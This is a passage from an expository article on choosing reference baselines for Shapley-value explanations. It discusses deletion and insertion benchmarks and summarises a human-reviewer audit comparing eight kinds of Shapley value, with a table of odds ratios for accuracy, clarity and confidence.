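Proponents have two replies to the objection that the neutral reference depends on the output scale. Hentschel recommends centered scores for classification because they add up consistently across classes. This is a reason to choose one scale, but a lender who reports probabilities doesn't have to accept it. The second reply is to use a decision cutoff as the reference, because a probability of 0.5 is the same boundary as a log odds of 0 and every prediction stays on the same side of it. The individual Shapley values would still depend on the scale.

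The average also depends on the choice of population. The men-only model's average output would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 if half the applicants were women. Hentschel's background likewise depends on which rows are averaged, and the quantiles of Izzo and colleagues depend on the data used to compute them. A search for maximum uncertainty does not need a population average, but it may end at an input unlike any real person.

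Hentschel argues more broadly that the question should determine the reference level, as Merrick and Taly had argued for comparison groups. The same method can select rows near a decision cutoff, and explaining why an image is a 5 rather than a 9 calls for different rows than explaining why it is not a 4. This is the strongest case for neutrality, but it supports at most one reference per question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over a distribution when no single baseline is compelling, while Stiller and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

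### Choosing by benchmark

Deletion, a common test of explanations, might help choose a reference where arguments don't settle the choice, but it needs a baseline of its own. The test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's score falls, and removing a feature means replacing its value with another.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods changed substantially with what replaced the removed pixels. They also proved that, even for linear models, the best explanation depends on how the test alters the features. It ranks features by weight times value if the test sets them to zero, but by weight alone if the test adds random noise to them.

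For the model 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5), setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Adding 0.5 to a feature instead changes the output by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. So x₂ matters more under the first test and x₁ under the second, though neither test is wrong.

The reverse test, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data. The neutrality argument also requires the network to score all classes nearly equally when an image consists entirely of the baseline. Picard and colleagues found that, for most baselines, the network confidently predicted a class.

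In one study, baselines that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images. The study's proposed baseline, an image optimized to leave the network's last internal layer inactive, improved this trade-off. Anyone using the trade-off to choose a reference still has to decide how much strangeness to accept.

Martino and Tschiatschek ran into a related problem. Among earlier methods, one that gradually blurs the image scored best on their insertion and deletion tests, which also used blurring. They suggest that this shared use of blurring may have helped the method.

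### An audit with human reviewers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked whether such benchmarks predict what helps people. They compared eight kinds of Shapley value on five datasets covering maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews.

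For each case, a participant saw the model's score, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons based on those values. The participant then judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers randomly varied the kind of Shapley value without telling participants which one they saw, and showed some cases without an explanation.

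No reference did best on every benchmark. A zero baseline did best on deletion, and a variant that keeps only background rows with model outputs in a chosen range did best on insertion. Uniform references gave the most stable explanations when the inputs changed slightly.

The human results, adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience, also differed. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to cases without an explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

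| Reference | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Data | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Product | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows selected by output | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the explanations reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values, counterfactual references and the mean baseline clearly raised confidence, which the researchers see as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the data rule, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 1.09, which is consistent with anything from a sizeable loss of accuracy to a small gain.

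Participants found the product rule clearest and the zero baseline most confusing, even though the zero baseline did well on deletion. Across cases, none of the standard benchmarks was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Participants tended to be less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features, contrary to the common assumption that short explanations are easier to use.

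Participants tended to find the variant that selected rows by output confusing. This variant resembles Hentschel's method, but the audit did not test Hentschel's choice of rows near the average prediction. The result is therefore a reason for caution about selecting rows by output, but it does not establish that neutral backgrounds are confusing.

Differences in approximation accuracy may also have affected the ratings. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate each kind of Shapley value. The estimated top feature matched the one from a more thorough calculation in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual values. Participants rating the last two kinds therefore often saw a different top feature from the one the definition would give.
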